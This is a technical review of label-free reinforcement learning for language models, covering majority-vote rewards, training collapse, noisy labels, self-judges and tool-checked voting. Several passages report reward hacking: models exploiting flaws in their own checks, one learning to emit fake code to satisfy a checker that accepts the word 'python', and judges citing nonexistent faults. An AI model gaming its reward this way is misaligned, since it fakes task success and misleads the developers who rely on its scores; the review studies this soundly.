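Training with majority voting can be stable when the training set is small. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO containing 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while runs with 512 or more did. Repeating the three smallest sizes with different random seeds gave the same pattern. Training directly on the 40 problems of an AMC competition was stable too, and it also improved accuracy on AIME.

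The reward partly explains this. Once all the samples for a problem agree, that problem drops out of GRPO's updates. With 32 problems, the samples soon agree on nearly all of them, and the model has little left to learn from. With thousands, the samples keep disagreeing on new problems, and the model could remove those disagreements by always giving the same answer. Consistent with this, the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32.

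The limit probably differs between setups. Shafayat and colleagues trained on their 919 AIME problems for ten passes, or about 570 steps, without collapse. They used a larger model than He and colleagues did, and different problems.

Confidence rewards seem to benefit less from small datasets. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the decline still occurred, but later. Accuracy on these training problems fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty as the reward and stayed at around 14% with token entropy. Confidence rewards may benefit less because their scores almost never tie. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so even tiny differences in confidence can keep producing full-sized updates after all the answers agree.

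Easy problems also delay collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO where the untrained model's samples agreed most, a subset that can be selected without reference answers. Three passes through it caused no collapse, and accuracy was comparable to that from training with reference answers on all of DAPO. The same subset worked for Qwen3-14B-Base, which had collapsed on the full set. Agreement quickly reached about 90%, so there was again little reward left to gain. Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training could still cause collapse.

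### A self-check that kept working

He and colleagues also tested self-judgement on Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 9 can make 24 as 3 × 5 + 9. The model wrote an expression, then judged whether it used each number once and reached the target, and this judgement served as the reward. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000.

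The models did much better with this reward than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the models had begun to exploit mistakes in the checking. Accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved rose throughout. An instruction-tuned 1.7B model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple puzzle, and majority voting also appears to work for hundreds of steps before it fails. When Tan and colleagues used a model's own verdicts as the reward in mathematics, accuracy roughly halved. Checking a Countdown answer takes a few short calculations, while judging a long mathematical solution requires the model to detect a plausible-looking faulty step that it wrote itself. The self-check probably lasted because a small model could carry it out reliably, which is much less certain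 in tasks where the check can't be written as a list of simple steps.

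## When wrong labels do little harm

Before it collapses, a model trained on majority votes often does nearly as well as one trained on reference answers. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) collected earlier results and calculated how much of the gain from reference answers each method recovered. In one pair of experiments, voting recovered 98% of the gain for Qwen2.5-3B and 69% for Llama-3.2-3B. In the four settings that Shafayat and colleagues tested, it recovered between 55% and 100%.

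This is puzzling because a vote adds no outside information. If the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, training on the vote rewards that answer, and sharpening should make it more common. Yet when Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes for 20 steps, the model also corrected some wrong majority answers on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those had a right one afterwards. Luck in sampling would account for about five of these corrections. Only three of the other 68 problems changed from right to wrong.

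### One update, many prompts

Wilson and colleagues start their explanation with the training step, which adds up the changes computed from every prompt in the batch and applies the total to a single set of parameters. Most of the change in the model's answer to one prompt therefore comes from the other prompts. With batches of 64 to 128, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in its output on two Qwen3 models, and for 0.8% on a Llama model with batches of 64.

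A wrong label has little influence even on its own question. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 prompts, but the combined update still pushed the model toward the right answer on 82% of them.

A wrong label also leaves many rewards correct. Suppose ten samples contain one right answer, two copies of a wrong answer, and seven other wrong answers, all different. The vote picks the repeated answer, so it wrongly rewards two samples and wrongly denies a reward to one, but it correctly gives the other seven no reward. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

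### Shrinkage and misdirection

Each update is a vector, with one number for every parameter. Wilson and colleagues compare the update from votes with the update that reference answers would give on the same outputs:

vote update = (1 − β) × reference update + E

Here E is the part of the vote update at right angles to the reference update. The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the reference update that the votes fail to deliver. Misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of the reference update. Shrinkage acts roughly like a lower learning rate, while misdirection moves the model somewhere else. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

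cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Misdirection depends on how the errors from different prompts add up. As an illustration, suppose every prompt contributes 1 unit in a useful direction that all prompts share, and a quarter of the prompts have wrong labels, each adding an error of 5 units:

| Prompts in the batch | Useful signal | Total error, unrelated directions | Total error, same direction |
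|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| 256 | 256 | 40 | 320 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 160 | 5,120 |

The squared length of a sum of vectors is the sum of their squared lengths plus a term for every pair, which is positive when the two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. For unrelated errors, these pair terms average out to zero, so the length of the combined error grows only as the square root of the number of errors. The useful signal grows in proportion to the batch size, so it grows faster than the combined error.

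The first proposition states this for any B vectors. Let s be their root-mean-square length and ρ their coherence, which is roughly the average cosine between pairs:

(length of the sum)² = B × s² × (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

The length is s√B when ρ = 0, but it grows almost in proportion to B when ρ is positive and B is well above 1/ρ.

The second proposition applies this formula to both the errors and the reference update. Let ε be the share of prompts with wrong labels. Write s_e and ρ_e for the size and coherence of their errors, counting only the parts at right angles to the reference update, and s_g and ρ_g for the size and coherence of the reference contributions. Then

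R² = ε × (s_e²/s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

If the error coherence ρ_e is zero, the misdirection R approaches zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate ε. Otherwise, R approaches a floor of ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g). For example, suppose ε = 0.3, ρ_g = 0.02 and the errors are as large as the reference contributions. If the errors are incoherent, R is 0.22 for 256 prompts and 0.12 for 1,024. If they are as coherent as the signal, R cannot fall below 0.3 at any batch size.

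A larger batch can keep a wrong majority from setting the direction of the update, though it doesn't correct that majority. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, extra samples don't correct a wrong majority either.

Random errors are the simplest case. If a checker flips each 0-or-1 reward r with probability ε, the expected reward becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)r. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε, so the expected update is the original multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At a 20% error rate, the expected update is 60% as long and points in the same direction.

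### Random flips and a length rule

To test this, Wilson and colleagues recorded a compressed gradient for every sampled output, which let them calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same outputs. Two updates from reference answers differ when they come from different prompts, so the comparison needs a correction. Let X be the cosine between a vote update and a reference update from separate halves of the prompts, Y the cosine between two reference updates, and Z that between two vote updates. The corrected cosine is X/√(YZ). For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or 0.997. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

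Across five Qwen and Llama models, the corrected cosine for majority voting was between 0.997 and 1.013, within the margin of error of 1 for every model. On Qwen3-4B-Base prompts with a wrong majority, the reference contributions had a coherence of 0.0066, while the errors had a coherence of 0.0002, no higher than with random rewards.

These are the results for different rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training:

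| Reward | Wrong rewards | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Reference answers, 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Reference answers, 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen sample | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Trained reward model | – | 0.982 |
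| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | – | 0.902 |
| Response length | – | −0.415 |

The length rule rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. At a 20% error rate, it made as many errors as the random flips but turned the update about 73 degrees away from the reference direction. At 30%, the update was slightly more than 90 degrees away. This is the clearest evidence for the theory, because only the pattern of errors changed.

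The comparison among votes is harder to interpret because majority voting, which came closest to the reference direction, also had the fewest wrong rewards. How far an update turns depends on the size and direction of the shared error as well as on how coherent the errors are. The reward model's errors were more coherent than the length rule's, but the reward model's update was only about 11 degrees off.

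The main measurement also leaves out prompts where every sample was right or every sample was wrong, because reference answers produce no update there. Votes still produce updates on these prompts, and when the model never solves a problem, they can only reward a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included these prompts for Qwen3-4B-Base, misdirection within a batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected cosine was 0.985, with a margin of error that still included 1, so the extra movement had no clear common direction, but averaging over a batch of 256 did not remove it.

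### When an external metric is worse than a vote

A metric-based filter can therefore mislead a model more than a metric-free one. In the table, a checker with access to reference answers but a 20% bias toward short outputs does far worse than the self-certainty vote, even though the vote makes more mistakes. The trained reward model also did slightly worse than majority voting, although their margins of error just overlap. It had learned to score certain kinds of response higher, and it did so on every prompt.

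Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models to completion on decimal arithmetic. Random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the checker also accepted any output containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary result. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Accepting any output containing "Certainly" did less damage because the model could add that word and still do the sum, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Neither outcome could be predicted from the checker's initial error rate.

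Shared errors sometimes do little harm. In another test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark. The model stopped using the mark and reached about its usual accuracy.

Random errors aren't always harmless, either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards on a random share of questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the theory predicts slower learning in the same direction. Noise can apparently make some models collapse even when the average direction is correct.

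### Learning from wrongly labelled problems

If prompts share parameters, training on a problem with a wrong label could improve answers to other problems. He et al. tested an extreme case with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained it on 32 problems for which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Almost none of the majority labels were right during training, and none were after 100 steps. Accuracy on the AIME and AMC competition problems still rose.

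They also trained the model separately on each of six problems, using a confidence reward that mostly favoured wrong answers. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. The same thing had happened when the model trained on those two problems directly, so it was probably already close to solving them, which weakens this evidence.

Wrong labels may teach the model general habits, such as finishing a solution and presenting the answer properly. In Wilson and colleagues' first training step with reference answers, a program could extract an answer from only 67% of the sampled outputs. The rest get a reward of 0 whether the label comes from a vote or a reference answer, so both kinds of label discourage such outputs on every prompt. These habits can't easily explain the 13 corrected majorities, though, because outputs without an extractable answer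 don't count in a vote.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that wrong labels do harm. Zhu and Kang started with a published set of labels taken from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers and found that at least 16% of the labels were right. After removing those, they trained the same model on 12,769 problems with only wrong labels. Its accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training with correct labels, and no better than that of a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

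Models seem to learn little beyond format from wrong labels alone. In mixed data, performance fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, with a drop of 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. This doesn't refute the cancellation argument, which depends on right labels in the batch supplying a common signal. Zhu and Kang also made three passes over the same problems with fixed labels, and Wilson and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when training returns to the same prompts.

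### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Spurious rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

A random reward has the same expected value for every output, so it averages to zero after GRPO subtracts the group's mean. In gradient tests by Wilson and colleagues, the cosine between a random reward's update and the reference update stayed near zero at every batch size. When a model trained on random rewards improves, the improvement must come from something else in training.

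Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that stops GRPO from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12, but one with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.08. Clipping can therefore favour habits that are already strong. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it does not run, and training with random rewards raised the frequency of this from 65% to over 90%.

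Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that updates under random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the outputs are. Memorized test problems may also contribute. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. They add that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have memorized. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematical, but with general chat prompts its score barely changed on MATH and fell on AMC.

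These results make it harder to interpret accuracy gains from votes in Qwen models, including those in the He and Wilson experiments. Wilson and colleagues trained only Qwen3-4B-Base and did not train a comparison model on random rewards. Their gradient measurements are less vulnerable to this problem because they include two Llama models and give random rewards scores near zero.

### Agreement at each step and collapse later

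Training on votes and training on reference answers produced different results, even though their updates agreed very closely at each step. At step 20, the vote update was 14 degrees from the reference update on the same batch and delivered 98% of its useful part. By then, majority accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with reference answers. Single-answer accuracy differed much less, rising 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with reference answers. Doubling the batch size did not clearly close the gap in majority accuracy at step 10, so errors within each batch are probably not the main cause.

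Small errors can also add up across steps. Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.03 between the errors at nine successive steps, compared with 0.40 for the reference updates. By the first proposition, if the cosine stayed at 0.03, the shared part of the errors would start to dominate their sum after about 33 steps, but the runs lasted only 26. Most of the collapses that He and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues observed came after hundreds of steps, so the gradient measurements cover only the period when voting usually works.

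During collapse, the errors probably become correlated. *Don't Peek at the Answer* reports that the number of different final answers in a batch fell sharply as accuracy dropped. Once only one answer remains, nearly every wrong label rewards the same few tokens, and a larger batch only strengthens the shared error.

The paper's method blocks the most direct route to that error by updating the model only on the reasoning before the final answer, not on the answer's tokens. It still calculates rewards from agreement. Training remained stable, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for majority voting at its best point and 43.9% for reference answers. The method also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a graded reward, so excluding the answer tokens may not account for the whole improvement.

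Labels from the model's current votes seem better for fast early learning, but fixed labels seem safer in a long run. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's outputs with majority answers from the untrained model. These old labels were almost as accurate as the current votes, but they delivered only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for the current votes. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, however, training was much more stable with fixed labels.

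## Choosing and combining filters

Tao and colleagues consider metric-free filters more flexible because they use internal signals, such as voting and self-judgement, instead of an external metric. However, voting works only if a program can compare the answers, and self-judgement works only if the model can check the work.

### Which filters each task allows

| Task | External metric | Internal signals | Main costs |
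|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with known answers | Match with the reference answer | Vote, confidence, self-judgement | Writing the answers; sampling several solutions for a vote |
| Unsolved questions | None, unless someone can state the question formally | Vote on short answers, confidence, self-judgement | Expert review of whatever passes |
| Code | Tests | Agreement in behaviour, confidence, self-judgement | Writing tests; generating many programs |
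| Formal proof | Proof checker | Confidence, self-judgement | Translating problems; many failed attempts |
| Factual recall | Reference answer or trusted document | Vote on short answers, confidence, self-judgement | Keeping the answers up to date |
| Open-ended writing | Human ratings, or a reward model trained on them | Similarity among samples, self-judgement | Collecting ratings |

Voting works best on mathematics problems with known answers, where it is least needed because outputs can be checked against those answers. In reinforcement learning, voting adds almost no computation, but avoiding the need for labels helps only on problems that nobody has answered yet.

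Internal signals are often the only filters available for unsolved questions, but nobody can measure their precision on those questions. A developer could measure it on solved questions, but the unsolved ones are probably harder, and the majority answer is wrong more often on harder questions. Asking for a proof as well as an answer helps, because people and proof checkers can assess a proof without already knowing the answer.

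Metric-free filters lose their flexibility advantage in formal proof, because a proof checker needs no reference answers and works on any theorem that someone can state in its language, including unproved ones. Internal signals add little to the checker's result, though they can help decide which attempts are worth checking.

For code, voting has to be based on what the programs do, as in CodeT. Running the programs takes little time. Liao and colleagues measured about 49 milliseconds per short program, less than 1% of their training time. Generating the programs and tests takes far more computation.

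A program can count votes on short factual answers, but a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't supply it when checking. The model also has no internal signal that a fact has changed since training.

Writing has no single right answer to vote on. Yang, Fu and colleagues group creative writing with open-ended questions and complex agent tasks, where several outcomes may be valid and their quality depends on context and preference. A model can still score any text it writes, so self-judgement is the most flexible filter in the table. But it is reliable in far fewer cases than it can be applied to, as the results of Tan and colleagues in mathematics showed.

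### Voting by similarity

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, extend voting to translation and summaries by replacing exact matches with similarity of meaning:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a prompt.
2. A small separate model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. A clustering program groups the responses and keeps only the largest group, which removes off-topic ones.
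4. Each remaining response gets a score based on its average similarity to the others.
5. The responses with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, and training makes the model prefer the higher-scoring one.

With n responses in the group and eᵢ as the embedding of response i, the score is

score(i) = (1/n) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all j other than i

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If it were 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones, the score would be a count of matching answers, as in an ordinary vote.

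The table shows translation into English from German, French, Russian and Spanish. The figures are averages of the four BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Before training | Self-judgement | Confidence (low entropy) | Semantic vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 15.1 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.9 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
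| Llama 3B | 7.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 8B | 21.9 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 22.3 |

The semantic vote never made a model much worse, while each of the other signals sometimes did. It also took only 0.1% to 5% as long as the others to build the training pairs. However, it added less than half a point to Llama 8B, the best translator of the four, and confidence did better on Llama 3B.

Some models improve under almost any reward, so Jiang and colleagues also trained on the same pairs with the preferences reversed. This nearly always left the model worse than before training, which is good evidence that the votes carry information about quality.

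The embedding model adds outside information about which sentences have similar meanings, but not about which translation is correct. If most samples contain the same mistranslation, the method will select a response that contains it. The method also favors the most typical response. That seems reasonable for translation, but a story that resembles all the model's other stories may be the least interesting one. Jiang and colleagues did not test creative writing.

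### What a small labelled set can do

A developer who can't afford to label all the training data may still be able to label a small part and use it to supervise the filter. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their reference answers only to decide when to stop training on majority votes. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other test sets, so stopping there kept most of the gain and avoided the collapse. The labels did not correct any wrong votes, and the model still fell short of one trained on reference answers throughout.

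Labels can also show whether a self-judge is good enough to use. Recall the two illustrative judges from earlier: when 40% of candidates are right, the fair judge's selection is 73% right and the lenient judge's is 46% right. To find out which kind of judge it has, a developer can label n of the candidates that the judge accepts. If the true precision is P, the measured precision typically misses it by about

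√(P(1 − P)/n)

With 40 labels, this is 7 points for the fair judge and 8 for the lenient one. The two precisions are 27 points apart, so a sensible rule is to trust the judge if at least 24 of the 40 accepted candidates are correct. Calculated exactly, the chance that this rule would reject the fair judge is 3%, and the chance that it would pass the lenient one is 6%. With ten labels and a pass mark of six, those error rates would be 11% and 29%.

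About 40 labels are therefore enough, but they must all be for accepted candidates. The fair judge accepts 44% of candidates, so it has to judge about 90 to accept 40. The candidates should come from different questions, because answers to the same question are often right or wrong together.

A small labelled set can be enough to rule out a bad judge, but choosing reliably between two similar thresholds takes many more labels. Telling a precision of 73% from one of 68%, with a 5% chance of error either way, would take about 900 accepted candidates. Trying many thresholds on the same small set also tends to favour one that scored well by chance.

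The labelled sample also has to be as difficult as the training prompts. If only 5% of candidates are right, the fair judge's precision is 17%, and it would fail the 24-out-of-40 rule even though its error rates have not changed. A developer who expects the difficulty to vary should also label some rejected candidates. The developer can then estimate a and b, the shares of right and wrong candidates that the judge accepts, and calculate the precision for any mix of prompts.

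### Checking the vote with a tool

A small labelled set leaves the vote itself unchanged. To correct wrong majorities, Liao and colleagues give extra votes to solutions that pass a check by running code:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. A second language model turns the reasoning in each solution into a short Python program.
3. An interpreter runs the program. If the result matches the solution's answer, the solution counts as verified.
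4. Each verified solution gets five votes and every other solution gets one.
5. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and the model trains on it by reinforcement learning.

On the earlier question B, four samples gave the right answer and five shared the same wrong one. If one right sample passes the check and no wrong one does, the right answer wins eight votes to five. But if one wrong sample also passes, the wrong answer wins nine to eight.

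The check is often wrong, with only 73.2% of its verdicts correct on solutions written by Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B. The method therefore weights votes instead of discarding every unverified solution. Discarding them worked less well in the tests.

Weighted voting beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models and three benchmarks. For Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, but only from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The checks increased token use by 61%, but weighted voting with 16 solutions per problem reached 20.0% on AIME with 60% fewer tokens than plain voting with 64.

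The outside information is mainly the interpreter's arithmetic, plus what the second model knows about writing code. When Qwen3-4B wrote its own checking programs, it reached 39.8% on AIME, almost the same as with the second model (40.0%) and better than plain voting (36.4%). The 1.5B model gained less than one point from writing its own checks. The method should work best against calculation errors, since the program will probably repeat any misreading of the problem.

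A more complete check can improve accuracy more. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a solver can test a whole solution against the puzzle's conditions, provided that a second model translates both correctly. Plain voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while weighting the votes by the solver's results raised it to 78.5%.

In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model votes on an answer, but the final decision depends on the proof checker Lean. The system tries to prove in Lean that the winning answer is right. If the proof succeeds, every candidate with that answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Because the system checks only the winning answer, it needs one verification per group of candidates.

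If the proof fails, the system penalizes the majority answer and shifts the reward toward the others. Let α be the majority's share of the candidates and c the strength of the penalty. For a candidate i outside the majority, let zᵢ be the share of the other non-majority candidates that gave the same answer, and z̄ the average of these shares. The rewards are

- majority candidates: −cα + cα²
- other candidates: α(zᵢ − z̄) + cα²

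The candidates' values add up to zero over the group. With c = 1 on question B, each of the five majority candidates gets −0.25, each of the four correct candidates gets about +0.33, and the remaining wrong candidate gets −0.05. The failed proof therefore pushes the model toward the right answer.

A proof can also fail when the answer is right, because the system mistranslated the problem or did not find the proof. On question A, the four right candidates share the most common answer and the six wrong ones are scattered, so a failed proof would give each right candidate −0.24 and each wrong one +0.16. The method protects well against false acceptances, but its false rejections can train the model away from the right answer.

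In tests on three models, the method did better in mathematics than the other methods that don't use reference answers. Its single-attempt accuracy was comparable to that of training with reference answers, and its pass@k was higher. It works only on problems that the system can translate into Lean.

### Training the judge

If a model judges its own work badly, developers can train it to judge better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, do this with reference answers:

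1. The model writes eight solutions to each mathematics problem.
2. A program labels each solution right or wrong by comparing its answer with the reference answer.
3. The system drops problems on which every solution is wrong and selects equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the rest.
4. The model judges these solutions and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label.

The balance in step 3 matters because a weak model gets most problems wrong, and it could otherwise earn a high reward by rejecting everything.

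Chen and colleagues then had the models judge solutions written by a different model:

| Judge | Before training | After training to answer | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models reliably became better judges when trained to judge, but not when trained to answer. For the largest model, however, the two methods ended up less than a point apart. Even 69.5% accuracy is modest. If 40% of candidates are right, a judge with that accuracy on both right and wrong solutions would have a precision of about 60%, well below the fair judge's 73%.

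Training only on judging also taught the models to solve problems. The 7B model averaged 38.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after training to answer, and its solutions were about a quarter as long. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave 40.3%.

This method needs a reference answer for every training problem, so it saves no labels during training. The hope is to save them later, when the trained judge filters answers to unlabeled problems. In the study's small test of this, combining the trained 1.5B model's own verdicts with a majority vote raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%. Before training, adding the verdicts had lowered accuracy on another benchmark from 14.3% to 10.7%.

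Written proofs have no final answer to check, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the judge in *DeepSeekMath-V2* on scores from mathematicians. An expert scored each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor gaps and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The judge wrote an analysis and a score, and its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.

A judge can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while pointing to faults that don't exist. The experts therefore also rated the judge's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second judge to tell whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Adding its verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second judge, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate.

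When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, the proof writer often rated its proof as correct even though the judge easily found flaws. In training, 76% of its reward therefore came from the quality of the proof and 24% from the accuracy of its self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof earns 0 if the writer rates it perfect and 0.24 if the writer correctly explains the flaw. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

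As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the judge needed new training examples. Shao, Luo and colleagues had the judge analyse each new proof many times and had the second judge check every fault it reported. If the second judge confirmed enough of the harshest analyses, the proof received the score those analyses gave. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

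The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own judge. Achieving them took a great deal of computation, with up to 64 candidate proofs at a time for each problem and 64 checks of each proof. The paper does not compare this system with one trained without the second judge or the automatic labels, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

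This system moves from metric-based to metric-free filtering during training. The experts' scores supply outside information at the start, and the last rounds build on that information without adding any more. Its results are the strongest evidence so far that a model can usefully judge its own outputs for several rounds if it starts from good human labels.

### Rephrased questions and a slow teacher

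Some combinations, such as RLER's pooled votes, add little or no outside information and are meant to make the internal signal harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests two others.

Their first method develops the idea behind Co-Reward. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases every question. The model being trained then answers both versions, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other.

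In their other method, the labels come from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly. After each training step,

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

where α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, the old teacher's share of the mixture halves in about 69 steps. At 0.9999, this would take about 6,900. The teacher answers each question eight times, and its majority answer becomes the label. If the model starts giving the same answer to every question, the teacher won't immediately agree, so the shortcut earns little reward.

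The slow teacher is a compromise between current votes and fixed labels. When Zhang and colleagues froze the teacher, the accuracy of its labels barely changed during training. Freezing the teacher lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's final score on MATH-500 from 80.6% to 78.0%.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 14,000 of the DAPO problems:

| Source of labels | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
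|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.2% | 21.1% | 4.6% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Vote on the other wording | 73.8% | 43.8% | 10.6% |
| Slow teacher's vote | 77.8% | 48.5% | 14.3% |
| Slow teacher's vote on the other wording | 79.2% | 49.0% | 15.1% |
| Reference answers | 83.6% | 52.9% | 20.6% |

Rephrasing alone prevented collapse on the easier MATH problems but not on these. The slow teacher stayed stable on both. It needs extra computation because the teacher must write its own solutions. It also brings in no outside information, so its labels can still be wrong where the model consistently makes the same mistake. In a long enough run, the teacher might also collapse along with the model.

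### Rewarding novelty beside the vote

Training on votes tends to make a model's solutions more alike, which lowers pass@k and leaves fewer right answers to overturn a wrong majority. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, add a reward for novelty. Their method, EVOL-RL, compares the reasoning in a group of solutions using embeddings, as the semantic vote does, but it favours solutions that differ from the others:

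novelty = 1 − (½ × average similarity to solutions on the same side of the vote + ½ × highest similarity to any other solution)

The system rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1, separately for the majority and the minority. The rewards are then

- majority answer: 0.5 + 0.5 × novelty
- any other answer: −1 + 0.5 × novelty

A majority solution therefore always receives a higher reward than a minority one, however unoriginal it is. On question B, the wrong majority would receive between 0.5 and 1, and the right answers between −1 and −0.5. Rewarding novelty reduces the penalty on unusual minority solutions but does not correct the vote. Two further changes to the training algorithm also help keep the outputs varied.

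To see whether right answers survived when the majority was wrong, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of those problems with at least one correct sample. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with plain voting and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL.

Accuracy improved as well. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without their answers and tested it on AIME 2025:

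| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

The novelty reward mattered most in some tests but not in others. In this experiment, removing it lowered pass@1 only to 15.9%, while removing a separate bonus for less predictable wording lowered pass@1 to 6.6%. When the model trained on MATH-500 instead, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 the most, from 43.2% to 27.0%.

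The same additions also helped when reference answers replaced the vote, raising pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 12.7 points. Loss of variety is therefore a problem for metric-based filters too, and checking correctness better won't solve it by itself.
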